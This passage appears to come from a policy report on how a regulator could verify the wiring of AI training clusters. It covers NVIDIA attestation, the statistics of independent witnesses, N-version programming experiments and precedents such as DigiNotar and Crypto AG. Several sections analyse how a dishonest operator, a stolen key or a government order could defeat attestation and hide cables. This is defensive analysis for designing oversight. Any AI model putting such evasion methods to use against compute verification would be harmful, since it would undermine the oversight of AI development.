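The TPM on the switch tray has a second key, the endorsement key, which the TPM's maker certifies through a certificate authority that NVIDIA does not control. The endorsement key can only decrypt, so a verifier can test it by encrypting a secret to it. If the TPM recovers the secret, the verifier knows that a genuine TPM is present. Under the usual TPM procedure, the same exchange can also show that a particular attestation key is in that TPM.

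A regulator could in principle use this to avoid relying on NVIDIA's certificate for the attestation key. The benefit would be limited, because the TPM only records and signs the measurements that the tray's firmware takes during start-up and passes to it. If the first piece of firmware supplied a false value, a genuine TPM from an independent company would still sign it. The TPM maker's certificate also does not show which tray the TPM is in.

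Customers can add their own certificates to some devices. ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 keep NVIDIA's certificate chain in slot 0 and let the customer install other chains in the remaining slots. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* and *ConnectX7 Certificates* describe the same option for older cards. The switch tray's external roots of trust do not support certificates from anyone but NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026).

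A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data center hardware, helps explain what a customer's certificate contains. The specification has contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. Under it, an organisation with its own certificate authority issues a certificate for a key already in the device's hierarchy of identity keys, so the customer vouches for the device's key without replacing it.

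The regulator of the sixteen racks could use this by running its own certificate authority and enrolling the network card of each of the 1,152 GPUs. Its certificates would establish that a card is one of those in the declaration, whereas NVIDIA's establish what kind of device it is. If the operator later swapped in an unregistered card, the card would have no certificate from the regulator, even though NVIDIA's chain showed that it was genuine. The same check would expose a counterfeit card whose maker had stolen one of NVIDIA's root keys.

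The regulator's certificate would add nothing to what the card measures. NVIDIA's start-up code still generates the lower keys and computes the fingerprints, and NVIDIA publishes the values to compare them with. A fault in that code would affect the evidence under both chains. The regulator would also need a reason to believe a card was genuine when it first enrolled it. It could rely on NVIDIA's certificate or follow the card from the factory, but NVIDIA made the card either way. The regulator must run the certificate authority itself, because if the operator is the "customer", the extra certificate proves only that the operator recognises its own equipment.

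Enrolling the cards would not help to find the three hidden cables either, because these run between switches.

### A topology check inside one server

One NVIDIA tool checks how a server's devices are connected as well as their firmware. It is for servers that run several GPUs of the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell, in a security mode called Protected PCIe. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the tool attests each GPU and then each NVLink switch. If both steps succeed, it performs a "topology check" to confirm that the devices are connected as expected. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* reproduces a run on a server with eight GPUs and four switches, in which all five stages succeed, including the topology check.

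NVIDIA does not explain how the check works, but its lists of possible results give a strong hint. One list, *nvSwitch Claims*, includes identifiers for the switch and for its connections to GPUs. Another, *GPU Claims*, has a matching entry for each GPU's connections to switches. The program presumably compares the two, which would confirm each link from both ends. NVIDIA marks these entries as optional, and they appear only in the newest version of the lists. NVIDIA does not make clear whether the devices sign the identifiers or the verifier gets them from the driver.

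This is the closest NVIDIA comes to a topology witness, but it does not cover the network cards or any cable that leaves the server. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* requires one server of eight GPUs and four switches, all assigned to a single customer. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to the company's software kit, specifies the Hopper-generation switch chip. The GPUs and switches in these servers share a circuit board, so the check mostly confirms connections made at the factory. A remote regulator would need the underlying evidence, not just the "SUCCESS" line that the program prints for whoever runs it.

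Still, the tool is evidence that NVIDIA can build this kind of check when customers have a reason to want it. A company that rents a whole server for confidential work needs to know that its GPUs are exchanging data with each other and not with somebody else's device. Few customers have a comparable reason to want proof of how a data center's racks are connected.

### Vera Rubin and the switches between racks

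For the Blackwell generation, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts NVLink traffic. A remote party verifies the system with one signed report from the Intel processor and another from the GPU. The description includes no report from the NVLink switch, possibly because customers who only want to keep their data secret need to know less about the switch once its traffic is encrypted. If so, better encryption could reduce commercial demand for the evidence a regulator would want. The GB200 switch tray can still sign its own evidence, but a customer would have to collect it separately.

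Vera Rubin extends protection to the whole rack. VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale system with confidential computing across processors, GPUs and NVLink, encrypting every connection between them. For a June 2026 conference talk, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), planned to explain how attestation would cover dozens of GPUs, processors and NVLink switches as one system, and to discuss new uses such as fleet intelligence, the monitoring of large numbers of devices.

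A regulator could learn more from rack-scale attestation than from 72 separate GPU reports. If the evidence binds the devices together, it shows that they belong to one rack, and an outside GPU could not take part in the encrypted traffic without the right keys. But Nertney and Gilson list this binding among the challenges that NVIDIA had encountered. The binding is meant to prevent relay and substitution attacks, in which an attacker passes on answers from a genuine device elsewhere or swaps one device for another. A witness to wiring would have to solve the same problem, and in mid-2026 NVIDIA's own engineers were still presenting it as a difficulty for the industry.

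The individual Vera Rubin devices do not sign a record of what they are connected to either. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists what the rack's switch chip reports. Nineteen entries are in use, for firmware and configuration fingerprints, version numbers, debugging status and device identifiers, but none identifies the device at the other end of a link. Another 32 entries are reserved and return a fixed value, so the format has room for NVIDIA to add a fingerprint of the switch's neighbours. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* gives a nearly identical list for the network card, which also has no entry identifying the connected device.

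The switches between racks have the least attestation. In NVIDIA's newer attestation method, a chip signs evidence about its own firmware, but NVIDIA's list of devices that support this method includes no InfiniBand or Ethernet switch chip. NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2026), a chapter in the manual for its InfiniBand switches, covers only the TPM, which provides evidence of how the switch's host processor started.

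On this evidence, no NVIDIA product signs a statement of how a cluster is wired. In the sixteen racks, InfiniBand switches at either end of the hidden cables could prove only that they had started correctly.

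## What makes two witnesses independent

Suppose NVIDIA changed its switches so that each one signed a list of its live ports. To hide a cable between two switches, the operator of the sixteen racks would have to falsify both lists. That might take twice the effort or no extra effort, depending on how independent the two switches are.

In statistics, two events A and B are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. This means P(A | B) = P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Here, A is the event that one witness confirms a false topology, and B is the event that another witness does. If each makes this mistake in 1 percent of cases and they are independent, both make it in 0.01 percent. If a single fault causes every mistake in both, both make it in 1 percent of cases, and the second witness does not lower the error rate.

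That definition works for accidents, but a regulator guarding against deliberate deception needs a stricter one, under which no single person, company or government can make both witnesses wrong. Two switches that never fail together by accident might still not meet it, because one government could give orders to both manufacturers.

### What two witnesses can share

In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. Rausand's typical coupling factors are all things the items have in common, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location.

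Nobody has published a list for topology witnesses, but five kinds of independence follow from how network devices get their keys and firmware:

- **Keys.** A thief who steals one signing key cannot sign for both devices.
- **Design and code.** Different engineers designed the chips and wrote the firmware.
- **Factories.** Different plants made the chips and installed their identity keys.
- **Owners and commercial interests.** No company controls both makers, and neither maker relies heavily on the other for business.
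- **Governments.** No single state can order both makers to hand over keys or sign false firmware.

A pair of devices can easily have one kind and lack another:

| Pair | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two NVIDIA products under different NVIDIA root certificates | Root keys | Owner, government |
| Two NVIDIA network cards, one certified by NVIDIA and one by a regulator | Certificate authorities | Design, code, factory, owner, government |
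| An Arista switch and a Celestica switch, both with Broadcom chips | Owners | Chip design, foundry |
| An American and a Chinese switch that use the same open-source encryption library | Keys, factories, owners, governments | Part of the code |

Each kind of independence protects against a different threat. Separate keys limit the damage if one is stolen but don't protect against a bug, and separate code doesn't protect against a government order. Witnesses can also be partly independent, as with NVIDIA and Intel, in which NVIDIA owns a small stake.

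### Both have to observe the same cable

Two devices can be separate in all five ways and still be unable to check each other. In the sixteen racks, a Broadcom network card could report its own cable truthfully while an NVIDIA switch further in omitted a hidden cable from its list, and the two reports would not conflict. Intel's and NVIDIA's verifiers have the same limitation, because they check different devices.

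The observations have to be separate too. In an example from Rausand, two pressure sensors measure through the same tap. If solids plug the tap, both miss a dangerous rise in pressure, however different the sensors are. Similarly, two subnet managers from different companies would map a network by querying the same switch, and if the switch left a port out of its reply, both maps would omit it.

Finally, the statements have to describe the same moment. If a technician moves a legitimate cable between two queries, two accurate lists will disagree.

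For a hidden cable between switches, these conditions leave only the switches at its two ends.

### How much a second witness helps against accidents

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have a simple way to calculate the effect of shared faults. Suppose each of n witnesses wrongly confirms a false topology with probability p, and a share β of those errors comes from causes common to all of them.

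1. A common cause makes every witness wrong at once, with probability βp.
2. Each witness also goes wrong for reasons of its own, with probability (1 − β)p.
3. These separate errors coincide in all n witnesses with probability ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The chance that all the witnesses are wrong is therefore about βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. This ignores the tiny chance that a shared error and separate errors in every witness happen together.

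The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes this "beta factor" method in its handbook on assessing risk. The method assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. Most plant operators have moved to finer models, in which a cause can disable two components out of three, but the NRC still considers the simpler method useful where data are scarce. Data on topology witnesses do not exist, so the values here are only illustrative. With p = 0.01, the chance that every witness is wrong is:

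| Witnesses | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |

If a tenth of two witnesses' errors have a common cause, both are wrong about eleven times as often as two independent witnesses would be. Adding a third witness reduces the risk that all of them are wrong by only 7 percent. Replacing the second witness with one that shares only a hundredth of its errors with the first reduces the risk by more than 80 percent. A regulator with money for one improvement should therefore spend it on a second witness that shares fewer errors with the first, rather than on a third witness.

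### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best evidence on how often separate designs fail together comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

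Students wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Nine versions came from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested 28th version. Each input called for 241 results, and one wrong result counted as a failure.

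Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data, calculates that there would have been about 127 inputs with shared failures if the programs had failed independently.

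The distance between the universities did not prevent this, as the shared faults involved versions from both. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of the computer's limited precision. Several others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The students made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they copied from each other.

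Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already turned this idea into mathematics. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If a customer picks two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

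Independence would give only the first term, the square of the average failure rate. The second term, the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. They give the example of two coins that each land on tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands on tails half the time overall, but both land on tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25.

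The effect can be much larger than that. In a hypothetical example, 98 percent of false wiring arrangements fool no switch designs, while 2 percent fool half of them. A design chosen at random is then fooled 1 percent of the time, but two designs chosen at random are both fooled 0.5 percent of the time, fifty times as often as independence predicts. This can happen even if the designs' makers share no keys, factories or code. A relay in the middle of a cable could be one of the arrangements that are hard to detect.

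Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions of a program a designer would need. In one hypothetical case, each version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the goal is a failure rate below one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but the model requires seventeen. In other cases, adding versions eventually stops helping or makes the result worse, because an input that most programmers get wrong will usually produce a wrong majority vote too. If a regulator instead required every witness to confirm a declaration, adding witnesses could only reduce the chance of a false confirmation, though never below the share of cases that every available design would wrongly confirm.

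#### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment was not a fair test because students had written a small program with a casual process and too little testing. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had been more reliable than those in the critics' published experiments. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not tested for statistical independence. A NASA-led study of twenty programs, whose team included one of the critics, John Kelly, did test for independence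 and also rejected it.

Knight and Leveson made the stronger case, although their reply is a partisan source. They had claimed only that independence failed for one particular program, and they accepted that the result might not extend to others. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would lead to fewer shared failures, but nobody had run a controlled comparison at the time.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, pointed out that the experiment counted two programs as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce an answer has also failed. This is true of a flight computer, but Joseph's objection matters more for a regulator, who learns from contradictory witnesses that something needs checking. Two false port lists are dangerous only if they are consistent with each other. So a regulator should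 ask for complete lists rather than whether the declaration is correct, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

#### Whether separate versions still help

Even without independence, voting made the programs more reliable. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for three. In the NASA study, it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002.

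*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

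Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful, because majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting was therefore much better at removing one program's unusual errors than errors that several programs shared.

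To test how much diversity among programs helps, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve AI models solve 224 programming problems. They compared the benefit of voting with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of that expected benefit, but only 27 percent if one model had written all three. Changing the programming language made less difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. Most of the models were well behind the best of 2026, so the error rates are out of date, but the comparison still suggests that a different author matters more than a different language. Rival switch makers who used the same AI model to write their firmware could lose some of their independence without sharing any code.

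A common specification may also cause shared errors. Knight and Leveson did not think theirs had, but Ron and colleagues traced a few failures to an ambiguity about angles in that specification. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used three specifications in three different languages, but they called the independence "syntactic only" because one person had written all three. Switch makers would face the same problem, because a regulator can compare their port lists only if the lists follow a common standard. If the standard did not make clear whether to list a port that was active but carried no traffic, two companies could both leave it out.

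None of these experiments involved network equipment, so they cannot supply a value of β for switches. Testing switches might not supply one either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failure rates have to be extremely low. A regulator would have to rely largely on knowing what the devices have in common.

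### Against an operator who means to deceive

All these calculations assume that errors happen by chance, but a dishonest operator would cause them on purpose. Eckhardt and Lee average over the inputs a program is likely to receive, but the operator of the sixteen racks would look for the one arrangement of cables most likely to fool both switches. If one stolen key could sign for both switches, the operator would use it every time, and a low β would be no protection. No one has figures on how often engineers take bribes or governments issue secret orders, either.

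Counting the parties that someone would have to corrupt is more useful than counting witnesses. For each witness, the regulator lists every party that could falsify that witness's statement without help. It then looks for the smallest group that includes at least one party from every list, which mathematicians call a minimum hitting set. If the group has only one member, a single bribe, theft or order can defeat all the witnesses, however many there are.

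The lists should include only witnesses that can observe the hidden link. Suppose a cable runs from a switch in one half of the sixteen racks to a switch in the other half, and both switches sign complete port lists. The operator is already dishonest, so it does not count towards the total. A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies.

| Switches at the two ends | Foundries | Could falsify one end | Could falsify the other end | Smallest corrupting set |
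|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and NVIDIA | Different | NVIDIA, foundry A | NVIDIA, foundry B | One: NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA and NVIDIA | Same | NVIDIA, foundry A | NVIDIA, foundry A | One: NVIDIA or the foundry |
| NVIDIA and Arista with a Broadcom chip | Different | NVIDIA, foundry A | Arista, Broadcom, foundry B | Two, such as NVIDIA and Arista |
| NVIDIA and Arista with a Broadcom chip | Same | NVIDIA, foundry A | Arista, Broadcom, foundry A | One: the foundry |

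The last row is the realistic one for a mixed cluster, since the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes switch chips for both NVIDIA and Broadcom. That row's count is no higher than the count for a cluster made entirely by NVIDIA, but it ignores how hard each party would be to corrupt. NVIDIA could falsify its switches' lists with one dishonest firmware update. TSMC would have to copy secret keys during production or alter two companies' chips without their designers noticing, probably years before anyone laid the cable. A regulator could reasonably decide that this is too unlikely to plan for and disregard the foundry, which would raise the mixed cluster's count to two. Even if the foundry were included, NVIDIA alone could not deceive the regulator, as it could in an all-NVIDIA cluster.

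Adding governments changes the result again. NVIDIA, Arista and Broadcom are all American companies. If the United States could compel each of them to sign false firmware, its government would belong on every list, and the smallest set would have one member in all four rows. That would certainly concern a Chinese treaty partner, though it might not concern an American regulator. A Huawei switch at one end would raise the number of governments needed for the deception to two, and the United States and China would have little reason to cooperate in deceiving each other's inspectors.

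The operator also decides where the hidden cables go. If both halves of the cluster contain a mixture of NVIDIA and Arista switches, an operator with an accomplice at NVIDIA can connect all three cables to NVIDIA switches. The Arista switches will report their own ports accurately, but none of those ports will be suspicious. The smallest corrupting set is one again, even though the cluster has two suppliers, so a company's share of a cluster's switches is a poor measure of how well the switches can check each other. To prevent this, the regulator could require NVIDIA switches throughout one half and Arista switches throughout the other, so that every cable between the halves connects an NVIDIA switch to an Arista switch. Routing the cables through an undeclared switch would not help the operator, because the Arista half would still have live ports with no declared partner. This arrangement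 is an inference from the example, not an established practice.

### The price of requiring agreement

Requiring every witness to confirm the declaration makes deception harder but also produces more false alarms. Suppose each witness wrongly rejects a true declaration in 2 percent of checks. Three independent witnesses all accept it with probability 0.98³, or about 94.1 percent, so the regulator gets a false alarm in about 5.9 percent of checks. With daily checks, this is about 21 false alarms a year, compared with about seven from a single witness.

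False alarms quickly become more common if every switch counts as a separate witness. With fifty switches that each err independently at the same 2 percent rate, 64 percent of checks would produce a false alarm. Shared causes of error reduce the number of false alarms. If the three witnesses always raised theirs together, the rate would stay at 2 percent. Agreement is therefore harder to get when witnesses are independent, although their independence is what makes it valuable.

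A regulator could accept confirmation from any two of the three witnesses, which would reduce false alarms to about 0.12 percent. But someone who wanted to deceive the regulator would then need to corrupt only two witnesses. The chance of an accidental false confirmation would also rise, from one in a million to about 300 in a million if p is 0.01 and the witnesses are independent.

Knight and Leveson describe two systems that kept the strict rule and prepared for disagreement. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe response that did not depend on knowing which program was wrong.

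A regulator could do the equivalent by repeating the query and sending an inspector if the disagreement continued. If false alarms had only brief and unrelated causes, such as a technician moving a cable, one repetition would reduce the rate from 5.9 percent to about 0.35 percent. Repetition would not help with lasting causes, like the memory repairs that made genuine NVIDIA GPUs fail attestation. An operator could also deliberately cause false alarms by moving legitimate cables during queries, hoping that inspectors would stop responding to them.

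## How a shared endorser can make every witness wrong

In a cluster with only NVIDIA switches, the smallest corrupting set has one member, NVIDIA itself. So one company could deceive the regulator, but that doesn't make a deception likely. The full argument against relying on one firm has three premises:

1. An endorser can be mistaken, robbed, compelled or self-interested.
2. Any of these affects every device the endorser certifies.
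3. The regulator has no other way to check the wiring.

If all three premises are true, a single failure at NVIDIA could lead the regulator to accept a false topology, however many devices confirm it. Nobody has published the argument in this form for AI clusters. The precedents for the first premise come from other industries, so applying them to the sixteen racks is an inference. The argument also still assumes that each NVIDIA switch signs a list of its live ports, so hiding the three cables would require a false list at both ends.

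### Mistakes and stolen keys

A certified product can have a serious fault for years. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that a code library from the German chip maker Infineon generated weak encryption keys. An attacker with enough computing power could work out a private key from the public one. The library was in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards and in the TPMs of several laptop brands, so a buyer who chose two brands as a precaution could have had the same fault in both.

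A comparable fault in NVIDIA's firmware might make a switch fail to report ports in some unusual mode. To hide a link this way, the operator would have to find the fault before NVIDIA or the regulator did, and then connect cables to the affected ports. Any update might fix the fault and reveal the cables, so the operator couldn't rely on the fault to keep a link hidden through months of training.

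The best-known theft from a certifier happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites. An intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, according to the security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in. One of them was valid for all of Google's sites, and someone used it in August to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but didn't warn the public.

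The Google certificate was discovered because the Chrome browser had its own list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. An Iranian user saw Chrome's warning and posted about it. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

DigiNotar ran separate certificate authorities for different purposes, including one for the Dutch government. But all their servers belonged to one network domain, and the intruder gained access to all of them. NVIDIA also has several root keys, and outsiders can't tell whether it separates them any better.

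A thief who stole the key of an NVIDIA certificate authority could invent a switch that appeared genuine, but a regulator who had registered every switch at installation would notice it. False firmware on a real switch would get past that register, but the thief would need NVIDIA's signature on both the firmware and a matching reference value, and NVIDIA keeps its reference values under a separate root. An employee with authority over releases might be able to get both signatures without stealing anything.

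Researchers have also published forgeries of hardware attestation for several companies' chips, so a regulator can't assume that only genuine devices produce valid signatures.

Using a stolen key depends on the operator more than exploiting a firmware fault does. The forged list has to reach the verifier in place of the real one, and the operator controls the network and logins the verifier uses to request it. A thief with no accomplice at the site could not swap the lists and would have no reason to, having no cables to hide.

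### Orders and hidden owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. For decades the company sold many governments machines whose codes the two services could break. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA left in 2018. The Washington Post, with the broadcasters ZDF and SRF, revealed the full story in 2020, drawing largely on an internal CIA history.

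The secret nearly came out several times. Some of the company's engineers suspected that the machines had deliberate weaknesses. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the machines were rigged. Some countries suspended their orders, but Iran soon resumed buying. The Soviet Union and China had never bought the machines, because they suspected the company's ties to the West.

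Unlike Crypto AG, NVIDIA is a listed company with known shareholders, so an intelligence service could hardly buy it in secret. A government order is easier to imagine. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compares NVIDIA's position with Apple's in its dispute with the FBI over an iPhone. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the phone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, which would have meant writing special software and signing it with Apple's key. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. No higher court decided whether the government could compel a manufacturer to do this, so it is uncertain whether a company would have to obey a similar order about switch firmware.

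In one respect, false switches would be easier to conceal than Crypto AG's machines. Crypto AG had to deceive the machines' owners, who had good reason to take them apart. In the sixteen racks, the owner is part of the deception, so only the regulator has a reason to look inside.

An order to NVIDIA could hide the three cables only if the operator had laid them and installed the false firmware. But an order could harm an honest operator without help from anyone inside the data center. False firmware, delivered as a routine update, could report links that did not exist. NVIDIA could also revoke the certificates of genuine switches, making a compliant cluster fail every check. The operator could rebut the false report by inviting inspectors to look at the cables, but it would have no similar way to answer a revoked certificate.

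### How far one failure would spread

The second premise is too strong as it stands, since different failures reach different devices:

| What goes wrong | What the operator would still have to do | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|
| A firmware fault hides some ports | Find the fault and connect the cables to those ports | Switches with that firmware |
| A thief copies one switch's keys | Lay the cables and substitute forged lists | One switch |
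| A thief steals an authority's key | The same, and get false identities past the regulator's records | Devices below that authority |
| A government orders false firmware | Lay the cables and install the firmware | Any product whose firmware NVIDIA signs |
| NVIDIA chooses to help the operator | The same | The same |

Only an order or a decision by the company itself could affect every device. But if all three cables run between the same two switches, the operator needs only two false lists. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that one failure can affect both ends of a hidden link. This is true of every row except the theft of a single switch's keys, where a second theft would be enough to affect the other end.

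False firmware would be easier to notice if NVIDIA made it for one customer. NVIDIA publishes its reference values, so a regulator who archived them could find a release that nobody else was using. To avoid this, NVIDIA would have to put the false behaviour in a release for all customers and activate it only in certain clusters. Many more people would then have a copy of the evidence, though few could read it.

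### Fleet Intelligence and the regulator's own view

The third premise is the weakest, because a regulator can send someone to look at the cables. It is closer to the truth between visits, when the regulator has only signed evidence. The United States is now moving towards relying on such evidence for the location of chips, with NVIDIA supplying it.

Fleet Intelligence is an NVIDIA service that monitors GPUs in customers' data centers. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send data on the server's condition to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA says the service also checks the GPU's integrity. The agent collects measurements signed by the GPU and sends them to NRAS, NVIDIA's own verifier, which returns a pass or a fail. This check runs daily or on request. It works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, while older Hopper GPUs get only the monitoring.

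Fleet Intelligence was generally optional until late November 2026, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered an earlier report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips. The checks would support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

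The announcement came two weeks after new American rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, who would gladly adopt the tool if it helped those customers get approval. The need for a licence may therefore do more than NVIDIA's terms of sale to bring operators into the system.

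For these audits, NVIDIA is both endorser and verifier of its own chips, and it runs the service that stores the result. BIS can read the agent's code, which NVIDIA has published, but the code that decides whether a GPU passes runs at NVIDIA. BIS has other sources, including its own audits, and NVIDIA intends to keep visiting customers' sites.

Fleet Intelligence would not find the three hidden cables, because every GPU in the sixteen racks would pass its integrity check. The agent does collect some data on NVLink and networking, but NVIDIA's account of the check covers only the GPU's own configuration. Location data would not help either. Methods that time signals between a chip and known servers can locate the chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported by Voltgrid News. This is too coarse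 to distinguish neighbouring data centers, let alone two halves of one hall.

NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells chips to the companies whose chips it checks. If a check failed, NVIDIA could lose a customer and face questions about why it sold to that customer. This might make NVIDIA slow to investigate an ambiguous result, though it gives NVIDIA no obvious reason to falsify one.

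### What senators alleged and what NVIDIA answered

Congress was examining a similar conflict of interest when NVIDIA announced the requirement. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from House members in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026 and testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

The senators were mainly concerned that Chinese companies had obtained restricted NVIDIA chips through other countries. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, alleged that Huang had lied about this to the public, investors and perhaps regulators in pursuit of profit. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

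Huang accepted that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed NVIDIA had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert them. He denied having lied. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing* (Combs, 2026) reports a similar "firm belief" that the company broke no American law.

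Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang said NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let NVIDIA look at some of the boxes during inspections. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that NVIDIA was still investigating.

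McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, argues that the hearings revealed at least a massive compliance failure and the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies. McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other NVIDIA customers after NVIDIA stopped selling to it, and that Huang did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire leaves it to investigators to determine whether NVIDIA knew of any diversion. The inquiry continues, and Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that some senators want to subpoena members of NVIDIA's board.

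These allegations concern sales and public statements, not certificates or firmware, so they are not evidence that NVIDIA would sign a false port list. They do bear on whether a regulator can rely on the company. NVIDIA can certify a GPU correctly and still not know where it went, because a smuggled GPU has the same valid certificate as any other. If McGuire is right, a Senate committee could not get a basic number from the chief executive even under oath.

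### China's questions about the H20

China had raised doubts about NVIDIA's loyalties more than a year earlier. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned the company to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways into a device) in its H20 GPU. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator's reasons were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American experts had described NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature. Neither reason involved a specific flaw that Chinese engineers had found in the H20.

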